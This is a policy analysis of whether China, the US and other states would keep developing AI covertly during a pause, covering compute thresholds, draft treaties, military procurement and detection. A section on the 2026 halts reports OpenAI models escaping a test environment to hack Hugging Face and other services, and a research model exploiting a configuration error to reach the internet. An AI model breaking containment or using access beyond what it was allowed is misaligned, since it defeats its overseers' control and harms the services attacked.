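# Would governments keep developing AI during a pause, and could secret programmes be detected?

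## What a pause would stop, and what would count as a secret programme

A pause in AI development is a halt to building AI systems more capable than today's. People who call for one mostly fear that developers will soon build a system nobody can control. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would be reason enough to stop, and that a halt would also ease other dangers, such as mass unemployment and conflict between states racing to develop AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, and their report includes a full draft treaty.

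A handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese, build the strongest systems, but governments could build them too. A *state-run programme* is AI development that a government, its armed forces or its own laboratories direct or pay for. It can be done openly, and it becomes a *secret programme* only if a pause forbids the work and the government conceals it from the other parties. Much of what people imagine as secret government AI doesn't meet both conditions. A Chinese army laboratory that carried on after American companies had stopped voluntarily would not be breaking a promise. An air force that ran a current model on a classified network would be hiding something, but probably nothing that a pause forbids.

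### Who stops, and on what terms

Western companies could stop alone, by choice or because their own governments made them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States halted, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a similar estimate, with Chinese developers six to seven months behind, but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Chinese developers move quickly partly because they learn from the outputs of American models and reuse efficiency gains that American companies have already proven. The article estimates that without a leader to follow they would be 13 to 14 months behind, so an American slowdown would slow them too. This argument suits the slowdown the article discusses, but it is much weaker for a full stop lasting years, because Chinese developers would overtake American companies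 even if they progressed slowly.

In a unilateral pause of this kind, foreign governments have not promised to stop, so they need not hide their work. Western intelligence agencies would still want to know how far those governments had got, but a Chinese or Russian project would be competition rather than a breach of an agreement.

In a conditional pause, companies stop as long as their rivals do too. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post by Tech Trenches, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, made such a pledge in June 2026. The post dismisses it as "a pledge that never has to be kept". In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) proposes a stronger first step, in which the United States would pause AI research and development at once to show China it was serious,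 then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. It would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed set on racing, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

Conditions like these give governments a reason to conceal AI development. A government could let its companies announce a halt, move the work into its own laboratories and benefit from everyone else's restraint. Western companies would need a way to tell whether their condition for pausing still held, and a false alarm could lead them all to resume development.

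An agreed pause binds states. In Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, the United States and China lead a coalition, and either can veto the decisions of its technical body. Every member promises to respect the limits itself and to impose them on everyone in its jurisdiction. A secret programme breaches an obligation between governments only under this kind of pause. Scher and colleagues expect some governments to run one anyway, and they name covert state-backed projects inside member countries as a threat to the agreement, alongside countries that never join.

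### The calls and halts of 2026

In July 2026 models belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, and four other services. On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that would make it possible to deliberately slow automated AI development later, but they did not ask for a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the message (Choussat and Khoja, 2026, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*). Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, put the number of signatories at more than 1,100 and noted that Beijing had so far shown no sign of wanting to slow.

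Anthropic's chief executive went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on preventing the risks can keep up (Amodei, 2026). He has never endorsed a full stop. In his second essay on the subject, at the end of November, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Lifland quotes this line and disagrees with it.

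The companies did halt some of their own work. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, though smaller training runs continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Its largest planned run was still on hold when Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) appeared on 26 August. A second halt began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and lasted 11 days. OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

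In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model acquires its general abilities, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that no incident prompted the delay, in a passage reposted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). The delay was still in effect in early December, and Anthropic may extend it if security has not improved enough by January, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes.

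So nobody has yet tried a pause. Each of these halts bound one company, covered part of its work and was planned in weeks.

They do show the verification problem on a small scale. Tech Trenches' author objects that no outsider saw the original November start date or will see the day pretraining begins, so Anthropic's own documents are the only evidence of a delay. He believes there was one, because the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. That is a sensible reason to believe a listed company, but it doesn't apply to a defence ministry, because ministries don't file prospectuses.

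### Training a new model and using an old one

The armed forces of several countries want AI for picking out targets, steering drones, attacking and defending computer networks, and planning operations. Existing models can be used for all of these. Most proposals for a pause would restrict training more capable models rather than running finished ones (inference). Scher and colleagues want to stop AI capabilities from advancing while people keep using the systems they have. They would limit the size of training runs and groups of chips, and restrict research on certain subjects. A targeting system built on a current model could stay within all these limits, so a great deal of military AI could lawfully continue during a pause, and even improve as armies learned to use what they had.

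The line between using an old model and training a new one is blurry, because adapting an old model is also training. Under the draft treaty, an army that tuned a general model on its own reconnaissance images would be conducting a training run. It would not have to report a run below a certain size. A medium-sized run would be legal, but only if the army reported all its code and data beforehand and American and Chinese inspectors at the site approved the run in writing. The draft includes safeguards against leaks of classified data, but the American and Chinese armies would probably still be reluctant to show each other their targeting data. Some governments might therefore hide work that the treaty would allow.

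The same problem arises with hardware. The draft requires every cluster of chips above a small size to be kept at a declared site, whatever it is running. A hidden military data centre that only ran old models would break the declaration rules without advancing AI, and an intelligence agency that detected it from outside would struggle to tell whether it was training new ones.

Scher and colleagues themselves raise a deeper objection to the line, which is that limits on training are enough only while existing models are fairly harmless to run. Once a model can do much of the work of AI research, running it helps develop the next one, and the controls would have to cover use as well. Models may be close to that point. UNN reports that in November 2026 the evaluation group METR published a study finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. Choussat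 and Khoja therefore aim their proposal at automated research first. Inspectors inside the companies would limit how long AI agents work unattended and monitor how much computing power each company uses to run its own models. Such rules would constrain a government laboratory in a way that a cap on training alone would not.

### Measuring a training run

Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so these proposals limit the computation used in training, which can be counted. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. A training run is the computation that produces a model or makes it more capable, and its size is the total number of FLOP. Scher and colleagues' definition of a run includes pretraining, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A *compute threshold* is the amount of computation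 above which an agreement forbids or monitors a run.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, one H100-equivalent being the computing power of a single H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia. Scher and colleagues set it at 990 trillion operations per second in the common 16-bit number format. The size of a run is then

total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds.

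The largest cluster that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored is 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. These chips run twice as fast in a less precise 8-bit format, and at half their top speed in that format, the 16 together perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster reaches 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. At that rate, it would need 20 years to reach 10^25 and 2,000 years to reach 10^27.

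### Where the proposals draw the line

The dispute is over those powers of ten. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for verifying AI agreements and found that four specify thresholds. Besides Scher and colleagues' treaty, the four include *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, all from 2025.

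| Proposal | Forbids training runs above | Licenses or monitors runs above | Limits on the computing speed of a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for further training of existing models) | 10^22 FLOP (monitoring) | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None specified | None specified |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | Licence above 10^17 FLOP per second, ban above 10^19 |
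| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | Licence above 10^18 FLOP per second, ban above 10^20 |

The loosest proposed ban on training starts at a thousand times as much compute as the strictest. A training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would be illegal under Scher's and Al Ramiah's proposals, but Miotti and Aguirre would allow a licensed developer to do it. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, would have been banned under Scher's proposal but not under the others. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Their treaty would allow those models to stay in use but forbid anyone to train another on that scale.

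They set the number so low because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would take, and because the amount keeps falling. Better algorithms have historically cut the computation needed for a given ability to about a third of the previous year's level. At that rate, what takes 10^27 FLOP today would take 10^24 in a little over six years, and a fixed threshold would gradually become useless. For the same reason, they want to restrict research as well as training.

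But a lower threshold makes violations harder to find, because a violation can then take less computation and fit in a smaller building. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden facilities is the first part of enforcement to break down as the threshold falls. People who disagree about whether a pause can be verified may have different thresholds in mind, so it helps to know how large a run someone expects to catch before judging their claim about detection.

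### Three questions to keep apart

Whether a government would want to continue, whether it could, and whether others would find out are separate questions, and evidence on one is easily mistaken for evidence on another. Beijing's lack of interest in the July letter is evidence of what China wants, but not of how many chips it could hide. If a satellite search finds no hidden data centre, there may be none, or the search may have been incapable of finding one.

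An assessor can roughly estimate the chance of a successful secret programme by multiplying three probabilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 50 per cent chance that a government would want to continue in secret, a 40 per cent chance that it could do so on a scale that mattered if it wanted to, and a 25 per cent chance that it would then go undetected for long enough. The chance of success would be 5 per cent. However, the three figures are not independent. A government that expects to be caught is less likely to begin, so better detection lowers the first figure as well as the last. A government that does begin has presumably studied the detection methods and decided that it can beat them, which makes it harder to catch than a government chosen at random.

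## Judging whether China's state and army would continue

If American companies stopped, Chinese companies would be the most likely to overtake them. The Chinese government also owns laboratories, buys AI for its army and has more power over private developers than Western governments usually have over theirs, so it would have the means to continue developing AI. It is harder to judge whether its leaders would choose to, because most of what they have said about a pause was a reply to one American proposal that gave them little reason to agree.

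### What the state runs itself

Local governments in cities such as Shanghai and Shenzhen have set up state-backed AI laboratories, according to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), an American study of Chinese industrial policy. Three of the best known are Shanghai AI Laboratory, Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which developed the WuDao models. Peng Cheng's director, Gao Wen, also sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy.

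Shanghai AI Laboratory trains its own language models, called InternLM, and runs OpenCompass, a system for testing and comparing other developers' models. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays on July's World AI Conference in Shanghai, describes the laboratory as perhaps the best-equipped institution in China for evaluating advanced systems. It is also a commercial business and receives government support. This mix of roles would be a problem during a pause, because the laboratory best able to certify that Chinese companies had stopped would also be an obvious place for the state to continue development.

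Private companies drive Chinese AI more than the state laboratories do, though. RAND credits the companies with most of the growth and describes the state mainly as a helper. The state runs an $8.2 billion fund for start-ups, subsidises computing and is building a network to pool the capacity of public and private data centres. Some of this help is wasteful, especially the way officials allocate chips. A state-run programme that started tomorrow would probably begin with a private company's models and engineers.

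New hardware may change that. In July Huawei displayed the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links up to 8,192 of its own AI chips so that they work like one large computer. Triolo expects the first users to be Huawei itself, state-backed cloud companies, telecom operators and laboratories that need entirely Chinese equipment, while private developers with reliable access to Nvidia chips hold back. If he's right, the state sector could soon have large machines that no foreign government can cut off.

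### What the army buys

The US Defense Department reports to Congress every year on China's armed forces. The latest available edition, issued on 23 December 2025, covers events only to the start of 2025, according to The Tribune's *Chinese military threat grows, according to Pentagon report* (2026). The edition's main finding on language models, quoted in Times News Global's *Pentagon Report Warns China Closing Gap in AI Military Capabilities*, is that Chinese companies and universities narrowed the gap with American models in 2024. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) gets access to that work through "military-civil fusion", a policy of putting civilian experts and technology at the army's disposal. The Pentagon thought the models would be useful for writing code for cyber operations and for helping commanders make decisions. These findings are nearly two years old and, because AI changes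 quickly, may be out of date.

Purchasing records are more recent. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises the military records used in a joint investigation that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published on 20 November. In October 2024 the PLA wanted models from Zhipu, a Beijing developer, to run on an office network where staff could adapt them. In January 2026 it sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen models. A notice of 10 July 2026 specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a closed network on which soldiers practise breaking into computers. The model was to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

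In these notices, the army seeks to buy models that companies have already built. It could keep using them during most kinds of pause, although adapting them would count as training. The notices show only what the army wanted to buy, and the committees identified no live operation in which it had used DeepSeek.

The same investigators reported that people associated with a military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. They had "moderate confidence" that this meant a channel between the unit and the company, but they did not say what the visitors discussed. Of the investigation's findings, this comes closest to showing a joint project, but it is weak evidence because an army that was buying Zhipu's models would have ordinary reasons to visit.

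Chinese military researchers have also reportedly used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train defence systems (Baptista, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, Reuters, 2026). The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to monitor the security implications of trade with China, concluded in its 2026 report that the PLA is seeking Nvidia's most advanced processors because Chinese ones are worse (reported in UA.News, *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*, 2026, and Ta Nea, *Ο στρατός αναζητά προηγμένα τσιπ της Nvidia για οπλικά συστήματα τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, 2026).

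All of these American bodies look for Chinese threats, and the two chairmen behind the November investigation want to ban Chinese models from federal systems. The purchase notices they cite are harder to dismiss, since the PLA wrote them. But the notices are also biased, because an army advertises its least sensitive purchases and keeps quiet about the rest. They would probably look much the same whether or not the PLA had a large secret project.

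### The state's hold over private developers

DeepSeek is now partly state-owned. Graylin reports that the company has no conventional business model and that its valuation depends partly on expected state support. Central and local governments also want shares in other AI start-ups. Companies that plan to sell abroad often resist, because foreign customers distrust state ownership.

The state also regulates developers, who must pass government safety and content reviews before they release a model, as Hajdari notes. In July, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that officials were considering restricting foreign access to the most capable Chinese models, including unreleased ones. Leaders of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that they faced no pressure to stop publishing their models. He suggests that the laboratories may not have heard about the plan, that officials may have disagreed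 among themselves, or that the planned restriction may have been narrower than it sounded.

Many Chinese developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so foreigners can measure how good the models are. The House Homeland Security Committee considers open release a deliberate state strategy to make other countries dependent on China, while the laboratory leaders described their choices as commercial. Either way, if Beijing told its best developers to stop publishing models, outsiders would lose one of the clearest ways to measure Chinese progress.

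A government with this much control could enforce a halt. Lian Jye Su of the research company Omdia argues, in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), that central control may leave China better placed than the United States to respond to an AI disaster. But the same powers would make it easy to fake a halt. Evidence that the party can control its companies should therefore make an assessor more confident that China is able to keep a promise to halt, but not much more confident that it would do so.

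### Is there already a secret project to build general AI?

There appears to be no public evidence of a hidden Chinese project to build general AI (roughly, a system that can do most human intellectual work). The American investigators had a strong incentive to publicise one, but in public they describe procurement, chip smuggling and copying from American models. The House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) makes the broadest claim about Beijing's aims, which is that it wants to control everything from chips to applications, partly to strengthen its military. That claim is about independence from foreign suppliers. The November investigation has a classified annex, though, so some members of Congress may know more than they have published.

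Other evidence points mildly the other way. RAND found in 2025 that Chinese officials talked about AI mostly in terms of industry and economic growth, and much less as a race to general AI. Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, do name general AI as one of their long-term goals, but they do so openly.

How much should the lack of evidence reassure anyone? Suppose, with invented figures, that an assessor starts with a 10 per cent chance that such a project exists, and thinks that a real one would stay out of public view 70 per cent of the time. If there is no project, the public sees nothing for certain. The chance after seeing nothing is then

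(0.10 × 0.70) ÷ (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.07.

So the estimate falls from 10 per cent to about 7. An assessor who thinks large projects leak easily should lower it further, but the silence is weak evidence on any reasonable figures.

It is even weaker evidence about the future. Nothing currently forbids China from building more capable AI, so it has little need to do so in secret. A government that sees no need for a secret programme today might start one as soon as it signed an agreement to pause.

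### What Beijing refused in September

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei asked American companies to slow down. He also asked the US government not to sell China advanced chips or the machines that make them, and to stop Chinese companies from smuggling chips or renting them in foreign data centres. He wanted to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible", and proposed that the United States and others then try to bring China under similar limits on the pace of development.

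Chinese officials replied to Amodei's essay within days. On 14 September the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, complained of fearmongering and "vicious competition". The commerce ministry treated the essay as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), which took the ministry's remarks from the state-owned Global Times. Stan points out that the ministry was treating a company director's essay as American policy. President Trump had in fact rejected the idea of a slowdown.

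China Daily, another state newspaper, called Altman and Musk's support for Amodei's plan a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. China Daily also objected that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global". That objection is about who writes the rules, and the same editorial recommended that China and the United States cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone".

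Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) made the most detailed case. It quoted Zhang Xiaorong, director of a technology research institute in Beijing, as saying that the leading companies wanted to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers for everyone else. The newspaper noted that Amodei's essay appeared the day after Anthropic's plans for a share sale valuing it at about $2 trillion became public, that Anthropic was still buying enormous amounts of computing power and that OpenAI had just released a new flagship model. It argued that if these companies believed in slowing down, they would be doing it. That was a fair point in September, but less so after the end of November, when Anthropic disclosed its six-week delay in training, though so short a delay was unlikely to persuade anyone in Beijing.

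Chen Yixin, the state security minister, heads China's main civilian intelligence agency. His article in a magazine of the Chinese internet regulator is good evidence of how he sees AI, but poor evidence of his views on a pause. The Insider, a Russian news outlet relaying the Washington Post, presents the article as part of the response to Amodei's essay, but the two came out on the same weekend, so Chen had probably written his beforehand. In the passage The Insider quotes, he is writing about export controls. He complains that some countries use national security as an excuse to restrict access to advanced technology, and calls AI a new arena of rivalry between great powers.

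So Beijing refused an arrangement in which China would eventually accept limits, the United States would keep its lead and the chip controls would get tighter. Almost any government in China's position would have refused. None of these replies was about a halt that bound both countries equally and loosened the controls, which Washington had not offered.

### What China's leaders say about losing control

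China published the third edition of its AI safety governance framework on the day of the foreign ministry's reply. The framework, which an official standards body wrote under the internet regulator's guidance, warns of a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help build their own successors. It also says the possibility that technology may outrun human control "demands attention and vigilance". Amodei's essay is based on the same worry. The News International, citing The Guardian, quotes the researcher Gabriel Wagner as seeing "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government.

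China's top leaders have also raised AI safety. In June Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Dalian that the risks of "losing control of technology" were increasingly prominent and that slow regulation could have serious consequences (The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*). President Xi Jinping spoke about safety at the Shanghai conference in July, and a leading safety researcher joked that the remarks "could have been written by me".

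In Graylin and colleagues' collection, even contributors who attended the same conference disagree about whether words like these guide policy. Graylin's contacts told him that regulators mostly understand "safety" as control of information, and he concluded that proposals about AI escaping human control were unlikely to get far. Triolo thought that Chinese thinking had changed a great deal in a year and that the safety community there now deserved to be taken seriously. The September framework, which came later, somewhat supports Triolo's view, but publishing a standards document takes little effort. It would be stronger evidence if Beijing used the framework to stop a Chinese company from doing something profitable.

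### "Development is paramount"

Gao Wen, the director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, made the plainest Chinese statement against slowing down on 2 December, when he told a forum at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology that "development is paramount". The South China Morning Post reported the remark the next day, and The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* and Faisal's *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (2026) brought it to a wider audience. According to Faisal, Gao added that China should not hold back AI "simply because of one concern or another".

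This goes further than the September replies, because Gao was objecting to slowing down itself, not just to American terms. But he would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Many people who want a pause fear these same systems. On paper, Gao's exception could cover a ban on automated AI research, though probably not a general cap on the size of training runs.

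Gong Ke, who runs another research institute, told the same forum that evidence and market forces should set the pace, and he recommended mandatory reporting of AI accidents. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it. This is a reason to stop early, though he didn't draw that conclusion.

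These men are government advisers, not decision-makers. Xue helps lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that represents China in international discussions of AI safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judges the association's claim to government support credible but its exact relationship with the government unclear. A headline that "Chinese leaders" have rejected a pause therefore overstates what happened in Hong Kong. The people who would decide have not said publicly whether they would agree to a mutual halt.

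### How far behind China is

Every estimate puts Chinese models behind American ones, but the size of the gap varies. ChinaTalk put it at six to seven months. Shen (2026) reported 100 days in *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued*. Stanford University's AI Index, which Hajdari cites, found the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026. This last figure is a difference in scores, and converting it into months would require knowing how quickly the scores rise.

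People in the Chinese industry are gloomier. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Tang Jie of Zhipu warned that the gap might be widening. One analyst in Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) suspected that they sounded worried in order to lobby Beijing to let them buy foreign chips. But their main complaint, that the US has far more computing infrastructure, is easy to believe. Executives at the conference where they spoke said that American infrastructure was ten to a hundred times larger.

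Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, finds that most of the other advantages Americans often attribute to China would matter little during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but power is useless for AI without chips. Of 100 leading Chinese-born researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of the web, so developers in both countries start with largely the same, mostly Western, data. Qian's argument is about a slowdown, however. In a complete stop lasting years, ambitious researchers at idle American laboratories might well look for work in Beijing.

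### How much a Western pause would slow China

Chinese developers depend on the West for chips and for examples to learn from, and a pause would affect the two differently.

Practitioners told Graylin that Huawei's chips are roughly two generations behind the best international ones. Chinese companies therefore still do most of their largest training runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they use through partners in other countries. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, has allegedly used such chips in South-East Asia. But Zhipu trained a version of its GLM-5.2 model on Huawei hardware. Ta Nea reports that Reuters found computing projects in China worth more than $3 billion that use restricted Nvidia chips.

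If American companies merely stopped training, Chinese developers could still rent the chips in Malaysia, which might get cheaper. An agreement that covered foreign data centres could deprive them of much of their best training capacity almost at once. American officials have already begun to restrict this access for other reasons, with a rule in November 2026 meant to block remote use through third countries. Dependence on foreign data centres also limits a secret programme, because a government can't easily hide a training run in a rented building and would have to rely on the weaker or scarcer chips at home.

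Chinese developers also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the November investigation alleges some of them used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect those outputs. The investigation also found American companies selling them training data. In Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that Chinese teams catch up fast once somebody has validated a technical path. Lin was more cautious in the same discussion, saying that Chinese companies use up their chips on current projects, while OpenAI has plenty left for exploring.

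If the West paused training, finished American models would stay on sale, and Chinese developers could keep learning from them until they caught up. On the estimates above, that might take three to seven months. They would then have nobody to follow and would have to find new methods with far fewer chips. A Western pause would therefore do little to stop China from catching up, and would slow it mainly afterwards. Nobody knows by how much, since no Chinese laboratory has yet had to lead.

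### The case that China would continue

China has spent years trying to catch up in AI and is now close, which is the obvious reason to expect it to continue. Su calls AI a "core sovereignty capability" that Beijing won't jeopardise now. The government is also planning for continued growth. By 2030 it wants AI to be a $100 billion industry that adds more than $1 trillion of value to other industries, and the latest Five-Year Plan makes AI adoption one of its main strategies. Local officials also have reason to keep AI companies busy, because their superiors judge them partly on jobs and innovation.

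The army's interest is equally clear. Xi has set the PLA a modernisation goal for 2027, and the PLA's purchases suggest that it wants AI for command, targeting and cyber operations. Current models could do much of this work, but a general would still worry about facing an opponent who had secretly built better ones.

Distrust is probably the strongest reason to expect *secret* continuation. Graylin's contacts were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. A government that expects the other side to cheat has a reason to cheat too, even if it would prefer that nobody did, and it can tell itself that its hidden programme is only insurance. Better inspection of American companies might therefore do as much to deter Chinese cheating as better inspection of Chinese companies.

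### The case that China would stop

The Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and an AI system that nobody controls threatens the party along with everyone else. Its leaders have said something close to this in public several times. They may not mean it, but they didn't need to say it, and one of the warnings appears in China's own safety framework.

China would also lose less than the United States from a limit on computation. Under a cap on training runs, an American advantage of ten or a hundred times in computing power would stop mattering for training, because neither country could exceed the cap. China could also still carry out most of its economic plan, since putting AI into factories and hospitals requires good models but not necessarily new ones.

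Whether China should accept a freeze while it is behind depends on how it expects the race to go. Zhang argued in Global Times that a freeze would lock China into second place, which is a good objection if China would otherwise catch up. But if Lin and Tang are right, and especially if AI starts to speed up its own development in laboratories with far more chips, second place today may be the best position China will get. A freeze would give up a less than one-in-five chance of winning but remove the risk of falling hopelessly behind, so it is not obvious that Beijing should refuse it.

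The trailing country also has the most to gain from cheating a little, because a few months of hidden progress would bring it level with a rival that had paused. Some of the reasons that might lead China to sign an agreement would not make it comply afterwards.

### What to make of Chinese releases during the halts

Between July and September 2026, American companies halted some of their work while Chinese companies kept releasing models. This is very weak evidence of what China would do if the West stopped.

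No Chinese company had promised anything, and the American halts were short and partial. Models also take months to build, so a release in August mostly reflects decisions made in the spring. Moonshot released Kimi K3 just before the Shanghai conference opened in mid-July. OpenAI had not yet announced any halt, so the release can't have been a reaction to one. American companies also kept releasing models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, between its two halts, but that doesn't show that it ignored its own suspension of training.

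Most importantly, the companies' public releases provide almost no evidence about what the state or the army would do in secret. If Chinese companies had unexpectedly stopped releasing models, that would have been more informative, though it could have meant either restraint or concealment.

### An estimate, and what should change it

Whether China would continue depends heavily on the kind of pause. If only Western companies stopped, China would almost certainly continue, and would do so openly. The probability seems well above 90 per cent, and Chinese officials' statements in 2026 give little reason for a lower estimate. If the United States offered a mutual halt that also loosened the chip controls, the chance that China would accept might reasonably be anywhere between 20 and 60 per cent. That range is wide because nobody has made the offer.

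Whether China would sign a pause agreement and then continue developing AI in secret is a separate question. The 2026 statements are weak evidence on it, since a government could have made them whether it planned to comply or to cheat. The observations below would be stronger evidence.

| Observation | How it should change the estimate |
|---|---|
| Chinese officials name specific terms on which they would accept a mutual limit | Acceptance becomes likelier, especially if the terms would cost China something |
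| Washington offers a halt that binds both sides and eases chip controls, and Beijing still refuses | Strong evidence that Beijing rejects any pause |
| Regulators stop a leading Chinese company from building a self-improving system | Strong evidence that the fear of losing control guides policy |
| A serious AI accident happens inside China | Acceptance becomes likelier, at least for a while |
| The army shifts from buying finished models to buying enough computing power to train large ones | Continuation by the military becomes much likelier |
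| Leading researchers leave private companies for state or military laboratories and stop publishing | Secret continuation becomes likelier |
| Beijing forbids companies to publish their best models | Ambiguous, since it fits commercial protection, safety and concealment |
| Chinese developers train their flagship models on Huawei chips without trouble | China could continue more easily, whatever it intends |
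| The gap with American models widens quickly | A freeze becomes more attractive to Beijing, and so does stealing or copying |

Beijing can stage some signs of support for a pause, such as publishing terms that it expects Washington to reject or punishing a minor company. An assessor should give more weight to steps that would be hard to fake, such as shutting down a project that was making money or letting foreigners see a machine that the army uses.

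## Judging whether the United States, Russia and other states would continue

Like the Chinese army, the American government buys most of its advanced AI from companies. By July 2025 the Defense Department had given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop military uses for their models. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a website where its roughly three million staff can use commercial chatbots, starting with Google's Gemini. In 2024 Microsoft built an isolated copy of OpenAI's GPT-4 for the intelligence agencies, and since 2025 Anthropic has offered them versions of Claude adapted for classified material.

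On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to *Bessent*, an Epoch Times article by Frudd (2026). As with the PLA's purchases, most kinds of pause would allow much of this work.

A government that buys its AI depends partly on the seller's consent, but it can pressure a seller that refuses. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry, and then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. If American companies stopped development against the government's wishes, they could expect similar pressure.

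### Could Washington train a leading model itself?

The Energy Department is the most likely place for a state-run programme. Its 17 national laboratories, which include those that design nuclear weapons, run most of the government's largest computers. In November 2025 Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, which directs the department to connect these computers to federal scientific data and train models for science and engineering. The following month 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, agreed to take part. Genesis is public, and its stated aims, such as fusion energy and new materials, are a long way from building a general AI, but a more ambitious programme could build on it.

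The department's largest machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has about 44,500 AMD chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. If it ran at a third of its top speed for 90 days (7.8 × 10^6 seconds), it would perform

44,500 × 9.8 × 10^14 × 1/3 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

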